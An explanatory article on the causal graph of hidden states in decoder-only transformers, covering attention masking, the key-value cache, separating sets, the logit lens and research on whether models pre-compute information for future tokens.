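# The causal graph of an autoregressive transformer: how hidden states depend on earlier tokens and layers

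## What does a language model compute at each token and layer?

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for each piece that might come next. An autoregressive model writes longer passages by picking one next piece, appending it, and running again on the longer text. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their design had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only".

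To turn text into probabilities, a transformer computes a vector (a list of numbers), called a hidden state, for each token (piece of text) at each layer. Each hidden state is a fixed function of certain hidden states from the layer before, so we can draw the whole computation as a diagram of nodes and arrows. The shape of the diagram depends on the network's design, not on what the model has learned.

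The running example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", about an observation tower in Seattle. The prompt and the notation below come from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which studies where a model stores facts.

### From text to vectors

A separate program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) splits the prompt into seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". The letter i stands for a token's position, and T stands for the last position so far, which is 7 here. "Needle" takes up two positions. The model can also predict fragments. In Stanford NLP's code tutorial *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a GPT model gives "Seattle" a probability of about 0.976 after this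 prompt, and the second most likely token is "Bellev", presumably the start of "Bellevue".

The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, an embedding has 768 numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them step by step so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that came next in a large body of text. The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters, or weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which rebuilds the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, counts 124,439,808 parameters. The table of embeddings (50,257 tokens times 768 numbers) accounts for about 38.6 million of them, close to a third.

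An embedding is the same wherever its token appears, so it carries no trace of word order. GPT-2 has a second table with one vector per position, and adds the two:

```
h_i^(0) = emb(x_i) + pos(i)
```

Here x_i is the token at position i, and h_i^(0) is the hidden state of that position at layer 0, before any processing. The position term matters because attention, the step that combines positions, is a weighted average, and the order of the items does not affect an average. Vaswani and colleagues tried both a fixed pattern of sines and cosines and a learned table for pos(i), with nearly identical results. Many newer models use rotary position encoding instead. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes this as rotating the vectors that attention compares by angles that depend on position, so that the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens.

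### What one layer adds

The model then applies L layers in turn. Layer l takes the states of layer l−1 and produces a new state for every position:

```
a_i^(l) = attn^(l)( all h_j^(l-1) with j = 1, ..., i )

m_i^(l) = MLP^(l)( h_i^(l-1) + a_i^(l) )

h_i^(l) = h_i^(l-1) + a_i^(l) + m_i^(l)
```

The new state is the old state plus two corrections. Attention computes a_i^(l) from the states at positions 1 to i. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward network") computes m_i^(l) from position i alone. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call the attention update "global" and the MLP update "local". The MLP comes after attention here, since its input includes a_i^(l). (A footnote in Meng and colleagues gives the opposite order, but their own equation has it this way round.)

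Because a layer only ever adds, the last state of a position is its layer-0 state plus every correction along the way:

```
h_i^(L) = h_i^(0) + a_i^(1) + m_i^(1) + ... + a_i^(L) + m_i^(L)
```

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. They point out that whatever one layer adds to the sum stays there for all later layers, unless one of them removes it by adding its negative. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses the same update equation and calls the hidden state "the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t". Changing an early term in the sum generally changes the later ones. For example, the model computes a_i^(2) from states that already contain the corrections of layer 1.

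The MLP, the simpler of the two parts, multiplies its input vector by a matrix to produce a longer one, often four times the length. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (in the 2017 transformer, negative numbers become zero) and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each layer has its own pair of matrices, which it uses at every position. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the first matrix as a bank of pattern detectors and the second as the vectors that those detectors add to the state when they fire. At position 4, the "le" of "Needle", the MLP can respond to "Space" only if attention has already brought information about "Space" there.

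Real models also rescale each state to a standard size before attention and again before the MLP. The equations leave out this step, called normalisation. It works on one position at a time, so it creates no new links between positions.

### How attention combines positions

In each layer the model multiplies every state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. To update position i, it compares the query of position i with the key of every position j up to i. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A high score means a good match. The model turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the values:

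```
a_i^(l) = W_O · Σ_(j=1..i) w_ij v_j

w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_(n=1..i) exp(q_i·k_n / √d)
```

The second line is the softmax function, which converts any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose that at position 3 the scaled scores for "The", "Space" and "Need" were 0, 1 and 2. The weights would be about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the average would consist mostly of the value from "Need". A higher score for "Space" would lower the other two weights. The matrix W_O then converts the average back to a vector the length of a hidden state.

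Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because the dot product of two long random vectors tends to be large in magnitude. If the entries have mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Large scores push softmax towards giving one position all the weight, which they suspected makes the gradients used in training very small.

A layer runs this procedure several times in parallel, in attention heads that each have their own matrices. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and a_i^(l) is the sum of their outputs. One head can put its weight on the previous word while another puts its weight on a name ten words back, whereas a single head would have to blend the two.

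The sums stop at j = i because of the causal mask. In practice, the program computes the scores for all pairs of positions at once and sets those with j greater than i to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. In a seven-by-seven table of the weights for the Space Needle prompt, the 28 entries on and below the diagonal can be positive and the 21 above it are zero. Attention itself does not require a mask. The encoder of the 2017 translation model had none, so each of its positions could attend to all the others. A model that predicts the next token does need the mask, because the whole text is present during training and the model could otherwise copy the answer from position i+1.

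### The states as a grid

The hidden states form a grid, with positions along one side and layers along the other. GPT-2 small computes 7 × 13 = 91 states for the seven-token prompt, counting layer 0. Only h_7^(12) is used directly to predict the next word. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on interpreting directions in hidden states, gives the dimensions of GPT-2 small and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives those of a later and much larger model.

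| Model | Layers (L) | Numbers per state | Vocabulary | States for a seven-token prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 50,257 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 128,256 | 231 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 2,880 | 201,088 | 259 |

A model's grid of states grows more slowly than its parameter count. gpt-oss-120b has about 940 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but for a prompt of the same length, its grid has fewer than three times as many states. Nearly all of the extra parameters are in the MLPs, the functions that turn one state into the next.

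Add an arrow from one state to another wherever the model computes the second directly from the first, and the grid becomes a directed graph: a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows. This one is also acyclic, which means that no route along the arrows ever returns to the node where it started. The proof takes one line. Every arrow runs from layer l−1 to layer l, so the layer number goes up with each step and can never come back down. (Adding a_i^(l) and m_i^(l) as nodes of their own changes nothing, since the model computes them in a fixed order within the layer.)

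GPT-2's causal graph has the same arrows for any two prompts with the same number of tokens. The attention weights w_ij differ between the prompts, so how much passes along each arrow also differs. Geva and colleagues therefore treat each attention weight as the weight of an edge between two hidden states.

### Three uses of the word "causal"

The word "causal" has three meanings in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they intend.

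In "causal mask", the word "causal" refers only to order. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) defines causal masking as the rule that position j can influence position i if and only if j ≤ i. Engineers likewise call a filter causal if its output never depends on later input. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states that, as a consequence, the derivative of a hidden state with respect to any later token's embedding is zero. The mask allows an earlier token to affect a later state, but the term doesn't imply that the effect is noticeable.

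"Causal" in "causal graph" refers to the model's own computation. Meng and colleagues describe the grid of states as a causal graph, citing Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work made such graphs a standard tool for reasoning about cause and effect. An arrow from h_4^(5) to h_7^(6) means that the model uses the first state to compute the second, so changing the first during the computation could change the second. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) builds its graphs from the same nodes, one per token position and layer, and gives each arrow a number for the strength of its contribution.

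Neither the mask nor this graph depends on training, so a transformer with random weights has both without having learned anything about what causes what. The remaining use of "causal" refers to cause and effect in the data, which a model may or may not have learned. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT on real games of Othello and chess and tested it on sequences of random legal moves. They ran statistical tests on the last layer's attention weights to infer which moves had made which later moves possible. In their Othello illustration, move 0 flips the disc that makes move 2 legal, and the inferred graph's only arrow into move 2 comes from move 0. The model was more likely to produce a legal next move where the inferred structure was clear.

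Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, also infer a causal graph from a transformer, but for numerical time series such as climate or market data. They measure how sensitive the prediction is to each past value rather than relying on raw attention weights. After several layers, each state is a mixture of many inputs, so a large weight on a position no longer guarantees that the input at that position has a large effect. They prove that their method recovers the true graph under certain assumptions, including that no variable affects another within the same time step and that the model's window reaches back far enough to include every real cause. They say the result holds for any model that fits the data well enough, so it is less specific to transformers than the title suggests.

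Their objection to raw attention applies directly to the Othello method. That method needs the last layer's weights to represent the total influence of one move on another in a linear model with Gaussian noise. The link between clear structure and legal moves is interesting but does not establish this. Other work starts with a graph or an algorithm rather than a trained model's attention. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) is a theoretical study of how a transformer can learn the graph that generated its training data. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) sets the weights in advance so that the network runs a known algorithm for finding causal graphs. Much of the difficulty there is in ensuring that the resulting graph has no cycles, which is already guaranteed for the graph of hidden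 states by construction.

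## Which earlier states does a given hidden state depend on?

In the update equations of Meng and colleagues, h_i^(l) depends directly only on the hidden states in the layer below at positions 1 to i. These i states are its parents in the causal graph.

The ancestors of a state are all the states from which a route along the arrows leads to it. Its descendants are all the states that a route from it can reach. Every arrow goes up by exactly one layer, and it either stays at the same position or moves to a later one. A route from h_j^(m) to h_i^(l) therefore requires m < l and j ≤ i. These two conditions are also enough: stay at position j as far as layer l−1, then cross to position i in the last step. The counts follow:

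```
parents of h_i^(l):       h_j^(l-1)  with j ≤ i             i states
ancestors of h_i^(l):     h_j^(m)    with j ≤ i and m < l   i × l states
descendants of h_i^(l):   h_j^(m)    with j ≥ i and m > l   (T-i+1) × (L-l) states
```

### An example with 16 states

For a text of four tokens, a model with three layers computes 4 × 4 = 16 states, counting layer 0. The diagram marks each state's relation to h_3^(2), with P for a parent, A for a more distant ancestor, D for a descendant and a dot for none of these.

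```
layer 3      .        .        D        D
layer 2      .        .     h_3^(2)     .
layer 1      P        P        P        .
layer 0      A        A        A        .
           pos. 1   pos. 2   pos. 3   pos. 4
```

The three parents are h_1^(1), h_2^(1) and h_3^(1). Adding h_1^(0), h_2^(0) and h_3^(0) gives the six ancestors. The two descendants are h_3^(3) and h_4^(3).

The other seven states neither affect h_3^(2) nor depend on it. Two (h_4^(0) and h_4^(1)) are in lower layers but at a later position, and two (h_1^(3) and h_2^(3)) are in a higher layer but at earlier positions. The remaining three are in the same layer, where no state depends on another. These states can still vary together with h_3^(2) across texts. For example, changing the first token may change both h_1^(2) and h_3^(2), because both depend on h_1^(1).

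Each state at position 1 has only one parent. Its attention step has only one score to convert, so softmax gives it a weight of 1 regardless of its value. Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that other tokens never update the first one. In the Space Needle prompt, the states of "The" are the same as in any other text that begins with "The", and the states of "Space" are the same whether the next word is "Needle" or "Shuttle". Position 4, the "le" of "Needle", is the first whose states can reflect the whole name.

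Later positions have more ancestors, but every position is updated once per layer. Lee writes that the last token has only one chance to refine its representation, which is true only of a model with one layer.

### What an arrow carries

The arrow from h_1^(1) to h_3^(2) carries only a key and a value for each attention head.

h_3^(1) affects h_3^(2) through more channels than the states at earlier positions do, because it is the state that the layer updates. Like them, it supplies a key and a value. It also supplies the query, part of the input to the MLP, and the residual copy, which is the old state to which the layer adds its corrections.

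| Channel into h_i^(l) | From position i | From an earlier position j |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | yes | no |
| Key | yes | yes |
| Value | yes | yes |
| Residual copy | yes | no |
| MLP input | yes | only through the attention output a_i^(l) |

Keys and values affect the attention output differently. Suppose again that the scaled scores at position 3 are 0, 1 and 2, which gives weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the value at position 2 changes, the weights don't change, and the average moves by 0.24 times the change in the value. If the key at position 2 changes instead and raises its score from 1 to 2, the weights become about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The weight on position 3 falls by nearly a third even though its own key hasn't changed. A change in the query can shift all three scores at once.

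Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, treat these channels as separate edges when they search for circuits, the small parts of a model's graph that carry out a particular task. They connect an attention head at position t to each position t' ≤ t by three edges: the query from t, the key from t' and the value from t'. This lets them estimate separately whether a position matters because it affects where the head attends or because of the information it supplies. Their query edge is finer than the model's own computation, because they change the query only in its comparison with position t', while a real head uses the same query for all its comparisons.

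### Fixed arrows and changing weights

Two prompts of the same length have the same arrows in the causal graph but different attention weights. Lee describes this difference in the notation of graph neural networks, which pass information between the nodes of a given graph. The matrix A records which nodes are connected, and a separate number a_ij, here the attention weight, gives the strength of each connection.

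As Lee notes, softmax never returns exactly zero for a position that the mask allows, so these arrows never disappear completely, although a computer may round a very small weight down to zero. Training can bring the weight on an earlier position close to zero, but the mask prevents any dependence on later positions, however the model is trained.

Changing a token alters both the values passed along the arrows and the attention weights on them. In layer 2, the attention weight from position 3 to position 1 depends on h_1^(1), h_2^(1) and h_3^(1), because softmax normalizes over all three scores. Replacing the second token can therefore change how much position 3 reads from position 1, even though the first token's states stay the same.

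A large attention weight also need not mean a large effect if the token's value vector is small, apart from the mixing of inputs that Wang and colleagues describe. Lee cites findings that models often give the earliest tokens a lot of attention but small value vectors.

### Why new text leaves earlier states unchanged

Adding a fifth token to the four-token text gives the graph four more states, one per layer, and 15 more arrows, five into each new state in layers 1 to 3. All the new arrows end at position 5, because no arrow runs from a later position to an earlier one. The 16 old states keep the same parents, and the model computes them with the same functions, so their values don't change.

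Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves this one layer at a time:

1. In layer 0, a state depends only on its own token and position, so a new token at the end changes none of the old states.
2. Assume that the old states in layer l−1 are unchanged. Their queries, keys and values are then unchanged as well.
3. The table of attention scores gains a row for the new position and a column for the new key. The mask gives that column a weight of zero in every old row, so each old position averages the same values with the same weights.
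4. The rest of the layer works on one position at a time, so the old states in layer l are unchanged, and the argument repeats up to layer L.

Only step 3 needs the mask. Pustovit (2026) gives a similar proof in *Knowledge Packs* and notes that the result fails for bidirectional attention, where positions can also attend to later ones. In such an encoder, a new last word can change every state from layer 1 upwards.

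The guarantee covers only text added at the end. A token added at the front becomes an ancestor of the states above layer 0 at all later positions, and it shifts every later token by one position. Deleting a token from the front also changes the later states. A program may do this when a text exceeds the model's maximum length (1,024 tokens for GPT-2), dropping the oldest tokens to make room. The model must then reprocess the shortened text to get the correct states for it.

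### The key-value cache

When a new token arrives, the model needs only the keys and values from earlier positions at each layer. A program that writes text one token at a time can store these in a key-value cache and reuse them for every later token.

*InfoFlow KV* (2026) divides inference into two phases. During prefilling, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache. During decoding, it processes one new token at a time. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) counts three new vectors per head at each step: a query, a key and a value. The program appends the key and value to the cache and can discard the query, because no other position uses it.

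According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the cache reduces the computation that attention needs for each new token from order T² to order T. At the 1,000th token, recomputing everything takes 500,500 comparisons between queries and keys in each head, counting only the pairs that the mask allows, while using the cache takes 1,000. However, the cache takes up memory. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, calculate that Google's Gemma 3-4B stores 136 KB per token, or more than 100 MB over a conversation of 20 turns.

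Pustovit tested whether a program can fill the cache long before the question arrives. The experiment used questions that often require facts from two passages. In one condition, the passages were in the prompt. In the other, the program loaded a cache that it had computed from the passages alone, and the model processed only the question. The two conditions produced identical answers to all 500 questions on Qwen3-8B and all 200 on Llama-3.1-8B, including the 251 that the models got wrong.

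This worked only when the text behind the cache was exactly the same, including its formatting. When Pustovit built the cache from the passages without the marker tokens that normally start a message to a chat model, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.2% on Qwen and from 61.5% to 56.0% on Llama. The suggested reason is that the models had learned to expect these markers. Leaving out a few markers can affect so much because they come before the passages and are therefore ancestors, in the causal graph, of nearly every state that the passages produce.

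Pustovit found that joining two separately built caches end to end reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 78.0% on 200 questions. Processing the second text with the first already in the cache gave 84.5%. Pustovit attributes the loss to position encoding, because the positions in both caches started from the same number. But the second text's hidden states were also computed without the first text, so they didn't depend on it. Processing the texts in sequence corrects both problems, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

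### Rounding errors

The proof that the cache changes nothing relies on exact arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a long list of numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Programs with a cache often add numbers in a different order than programs without one.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two on three models at 16-bit precision, which keeps about three significant digits. In all 31,500 pairs of runs on school mathematics problems, the two texts differed within the first 128 tokens. At 32-bit precision, the texts did not differ in a smaller test of 600 problems per model and 32 tokens per answer.

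The 32-bit result supports rounding as a cause, but the size of the reported effect is hard to accept. The average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) is between 10.7 and 12.8 in one table but about 0.11 in another, for the same models at the same precision. Chodavarapu and Xu also report that, in one model, the states with and without the cache had almost nothing in common as early as the first layer. The average rounding error they report, 0.036%, is far too small to cause that on its own. The two runs may already have been processing different tokens, or the test may have been faulty.

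Qasim and colleagues found the opposite. When six models generated 30 tokens with and without the cache, always choosing the most probable token, the texts matched every time. Their proof of exact equality applies only if both calculations perform their operations in the same order. A program that changes the order can still produce a different token when two candidates are almost equally probable.

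### States that separate one part of the graph from another

A separating set is a set of states that every path from one part of the graph to another must pass through. Once we know the values of those states, knowing the states before the set gives us no further information about the states beyond it.

The simplest example is a whole layer. Every route from the input to the prediction passes through one state in each layer, because it goes up one layer at a time. In the 16-state example, the four states of layer 1 together separate the text from the prediction, and so do the four states of layer 2. Qasim and colleagues prove the general result that the next-token probabilities are a fixed function of all the states at any one layer. In the last layer, h_4^(3) is enough, because the model computes the prediction from that state alone.

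*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds the practical condition that the cut must come after the addition in the residual stream. The outputs of attention and the MLP in layer 1 do not form a separating set, because the residual connection carries the layer-0 states past them.

Qasim and colleagues go further and propose replacing the cache with one stored state per token, which would take 5 KB in Gemma 3-4B instead of 136 KB. They argue that the program can recompute every layer's keys and values from this one vector. But in the causal graph, a state at one layer directly determines only the next layer's keys and values. Those of higher layers also depend on the states of earlier tokens, so the program has to run the intervening layers again for the whole earlier text to compute them. If the stored vector comes from layer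 0, it's just the token's embedding, and the method amounts to keeping the text and recomputing everything. Storing a separate state for each of the 34 layers would avoid this, but it would take 170 KB per token, more than the cache.

The cached keys and values form another separating set. If we draw them as separate nodes, every arrow from positions 1 through i to a later position passes through one of them. Pakniyat proves that the cache for the first n tokens, together with token n+1, determines the next prediction and the next cache. The only other link to later positions is the text, since the model's prediction at position i may determine the next token.

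Pakniyat also calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic" of the past. The cache is sufficient, but the proof does not establish that it is minimal. The tokens themselves are also sufficient, and they take up far less space. The cache saves the work of processing them again.

Later positions can access earlier ones only through the cache, so editing the cache changes what they can read. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) describes the cache as the model's working memory and uses prefix tuning, which adds trained keys and values that don't come from any token and keeps the model's weights fixed. Pustovit altered the values in an ordinary cache by adding the difference between those for careful code and those for sloppy code. On Qwen3-8B, this raised a score for defensive programming from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9, while putting the examples in the prompt as text gave 3.67. These figures are rough because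 an automatic pattern matcher scored only 15 tasks. When the keys were changed in the same way along with the values, only 27% of the outputs were valid code. The proposed explanation is that rotary encoding rotates keys according to position but leaves values alone, so adding keys from different positions produces nonsense.

It is tempting to treat the last token's state at a middle layer as a summary of everything the model has read so far. In the 16-state example, that would be h_4^(1). But the first token can still reach the prediction without passing through it:

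```
h_1^(0) → h_1^(1) → h_4^(2) → h_4^(3)
```

Positions 2 and 3 have similar routes to the prediction that bypass h_4^(1), because layers 2 and 3 attend to the earlier positions again. The state h_4^(1) separates only the fourth token from the prediction, because that token's embedding can affect the prediction only through this state.

Li and colleagues use this to explain a result from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers had edited the last token's state to represent a different board, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted that board. Editing one layer had some effect, but editing several layers worked better. After a single edit, later layers could still read information about the real board from earlier positions. Li and colleagues suggest that a future method might do well to edit all positions at one layer, which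 would cover a full separating set.

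## How is the next word read from the last token, and what are the other positions for?

A language model predicts the next word from one hidden state, h_T^(L), which is the last token's state after the last layer. For the Space Needle prompt in GPT-2 small, this is h_7^(12), the state of "downtown". Three steps turn it into a probability for every token v in the vocabulary:

```
n    = norm( h_T^(L) )                 normalise the state
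z_v  = w_v · n                         score each token
P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)         convert scores to probabilities
```

The first step rescales the state to a standard size. Many recent models divide it by the root mean square of its entries and then multiply each entry by a learned factor. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the entries first. The second step uses the output (or unembedding) matrix W_U, which has one row w_v for each token v. The dot product of w_v with the normalised state is the token's score, or logit. The third step applies the same softmax function that attention uses to these logits.

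Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (1, 7), and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The root mean square of 1 and 7 is 5, so dividing by it gives the normalised state (0.2, 1.4), if we leave out the learned factors.

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Seattle" | (1, 2) | 0.2 + 2.8 = 3 | 0.844 |
| "Bellev" | (−2, 1) | −0.4 + 1.4 = 1 | 0.114 |
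| "the" | (7, −1) | 1.4 − 1.4 = 0 | 0.042 |

A state of (10, 70) would give exactly the same probabilities, because normalisation removes the difference in length and leaves only the state's direction.

Some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, use the same table for the embeddings and the output matrix, while Mistral and Llama models can have separate ones (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025, *InTraVisTo*). With a shared table, the logit of "Seattle" measures how well the final state matches the embedding of "Seattle".

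### States with no route to the prediction

Every arrow in the causal graph leads to the layer above, and the last layer has none above it, so the last-layer states of earlier positions cannot affect the prediction at position T. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that the prediction usually depends only on the last token's final representation.

There are T−1 such states. In the Space Needle example, 84 of the 91 states are ancestors of h_7^(12), one is h_7^(12) itself, and the other six are the last-layer states of "The" through "in". These six can't affect any later word either, because no later position reads them. A program that only needs the next word can skip the last layer's queries, attention outputs and MLP outputs at these six positions, but it still needs their keys and values, which come from the layer-11 states.

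The model can still apply the output matrix to any of the six. Applying it to h_4^(12) gives the model's prediction of what follows "The Space Needle". This prediction isn't needed when the model processes a prompt, because the prompt already contains the next word, but it is essential during training.

### Training at every position

Training uses text in which every next token is known. The eight tokens of "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle" give seven predictions to check, and the model makes all of them in one pass. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, adds up the error at each position:

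```
loss = - Σ_(i=1..7) log P(x_(i+1) | x_1, ..., x_i)
```

A prediction that gives the correct token a probability of 0.844 adds 0.17 to the loss, and one that gives it 0.01 adds 4.6. The causal mask makes the states at position 4 the same as if the text ended there. One pass over the text therefore gives the same seven predictions as seven separate prompts, with much less computation.

To reduce the loss, training calculates how each weight affected the error at each position. The error at position 7 depends on the states at that position and on the earlier states that position 7 attended to, directly or through other positions. It therefore influences how the model learns to compute those earlier states too. A text with 64 predictions has 64 pairs in which an error affects what the model learns to compute at the same position, and 2,016 in which it affects what the model learns to compute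 at an earlier one.

A state below the last layer can therefore contribute to the prediction at its own position and, through its keys and values, to predictions at later positions, and training optimizes it for both.

### Reading a middle layer

All hidden states in a model have the same length, so it's possible to apply the output matrix to any of them:

```
P_i^(l) = softmax( W_U · norm( h_i^(l) ) )
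```

This technique is called the logit lens, and the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) interprets the result as the token the model would predict if it had to decode that state immediately. According to *PatchLens* (2026), early layers often give superficial or apparently unrelated continuations, while later layers converge on the final answer.

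The method is known to work less well in earlier layers, because training optimises the output matrix to read the last layer's states. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) therefore restricts its analysis to the last ten layers. The tuned lens instead corrects each state before applying the output matrix, replacing h with A_l h + b_l, where researchers train A_l and b_l separately for each layer (*LLM Microscope*, 2025). *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) explains that middle layers may represent the same information along rotated directions, and that such a correction can undo the rotation. Brunello and colleagues avoid extra training by blending the two token tables, moving gradually from the input embeddings at layer 0 to the output matrix at layer L.

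Even accurately decoding a word from a model's activations doesn't show that the word affects the output. Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to reverse the number 13843234. The correct answer is 43234831, but the model wrote 43234381, with a 3 where the 8 should have been. When they decoded the correction that the MLP in the fourth-to-last layer added at that step, they found the right digit, 8.

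They then edited the model's internal vector so that it pointed more strongly towards the embedding of "8". The model wrote the 8 and the 3 in the right order but added an extra digit at the end. This edit shows that a strong enough "8" can change the answer, but not how much the original, weaker one contributed.

How a readable word can affect the output depends on its position. At the last position, the residual copy carries it up to the final state, where it raises that word's logit unless a later layer cancels it. Earlier positions affect the next word only through attention. If "Seattle" were readable at position 4 in layer 8, later positions would receive only what the key and value matrices extract from the states of position 4, and those matrices may ignore the directions that the output matrix reads. Conversely, *PatchLens* warns that information the model relies on later may never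 appear as a top-ranked token.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats the logit lens as evidence about what a state represents and tests the state's causal role separately by changing it. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) uses a Jacobian lens instead. According to the blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), this lens measures the effect of internal activity on eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. That is closer to a causal claim than a logit-lens reading, but the effect in a particular prompt may differ from the average.

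### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Later positions clearly use earlier states. What researchers dispute is whether the model computes anything in those states specifically for later words. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations:

- Pre-caching: the model computes information that doesn't help with the current prediction because it may help with a later one.
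- Breadcrumbs: the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and the same information happens to be useful later.

For example, at the end of "The Space Needle", the information that the phrase names a building helps to predict "is". If the same information also helps to predict "Seattle" three words later, it is a breadcrumb. Retrieving the building's city at this point would be pre-caching, because the city makes no difference to predicting "is".

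To separate the two, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which prevents the error at one position from influencing how the model learns to compute the states at earlier positions. The causal graph doesn't change. Position 7 still attends to positions 1 to 6, and the model can still learn which information to take from them. But training now improves each state only for the prediction at its own position. Any advantage of ordinary training over myopic training, which they call the myopia gap, measures the benefit of pre-caching.

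They first checked that transformers can learn to pre-cache. In an artificial task, each position received a random number x. The correct output was usually x, but with probability p it was the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. The efficient solution is to compute sin(10x) at every position in the first layer, before it is needed, and add up the ten values in the second. Two-layer models learned to do this under ordinary training, reaching a scaled loss between 0.003 and 0.096. With myopic training, the loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Ordinary training led to pre-caching even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sine values are never used.

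Language gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small from scratch on passages of 64 tokens.

| Version of the model | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, with earlier states supplied by the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model, and the myopic model kept about 94% of that reduction. The remaining gap of 0.12 means the myopic model assigned the correct token about 11% less probability on average. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one on the first few tokens of a text, where there are few earlier tokens to use, and then fell behind.

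The third row shows whether pre-caching makes next-token prediction worse. The model in that row received its earlier states ready-made and could use all its capacity to predict the next token, yet its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Preparing for later words apparently took up little capacity that the current prediction could have used. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

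In the Pythia family of models, the gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This evidence is weaker because Wu and colleagues continued training models that had already undergone ordinary training, using either method, rather than training them from scratch. The gap may therefore partly reflect how well each model adapted to the change. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so neither experiment could detect preparation for something hundreds of words away.

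*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds another explanation, which it calls circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at one position may also appear at others where it's useless. Finding that a state contains information unhelpful for predicting the next word is therefore not enough to establish pre-caching. The paper tests for circuit sharing by giving the model separate weights before and after a chosen position.

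### How far ahead do the states reach?

A model's planning horizon is how many tokens ahead its states hold information about. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured it in models the size of the smallest GPT-3. They took the prompt's states from every layer except the last, since last-layer states have no arrows to later positions. A separate network compressed these states into a short code, and the final state from which each generated token was read into another. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

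The horizon depended on the task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. It stayed high for later steps in a task where the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered nodes and the model had to write a path from a start to a goal. On the shorter paths, the prompt's states shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, which is consistent with working backwards from the goal.

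Each network contained two correct paths and a decoy. In the shorter version, the prompt's states shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model didn't choose as with the decoy. In the longer version, the ratio was 1.45.

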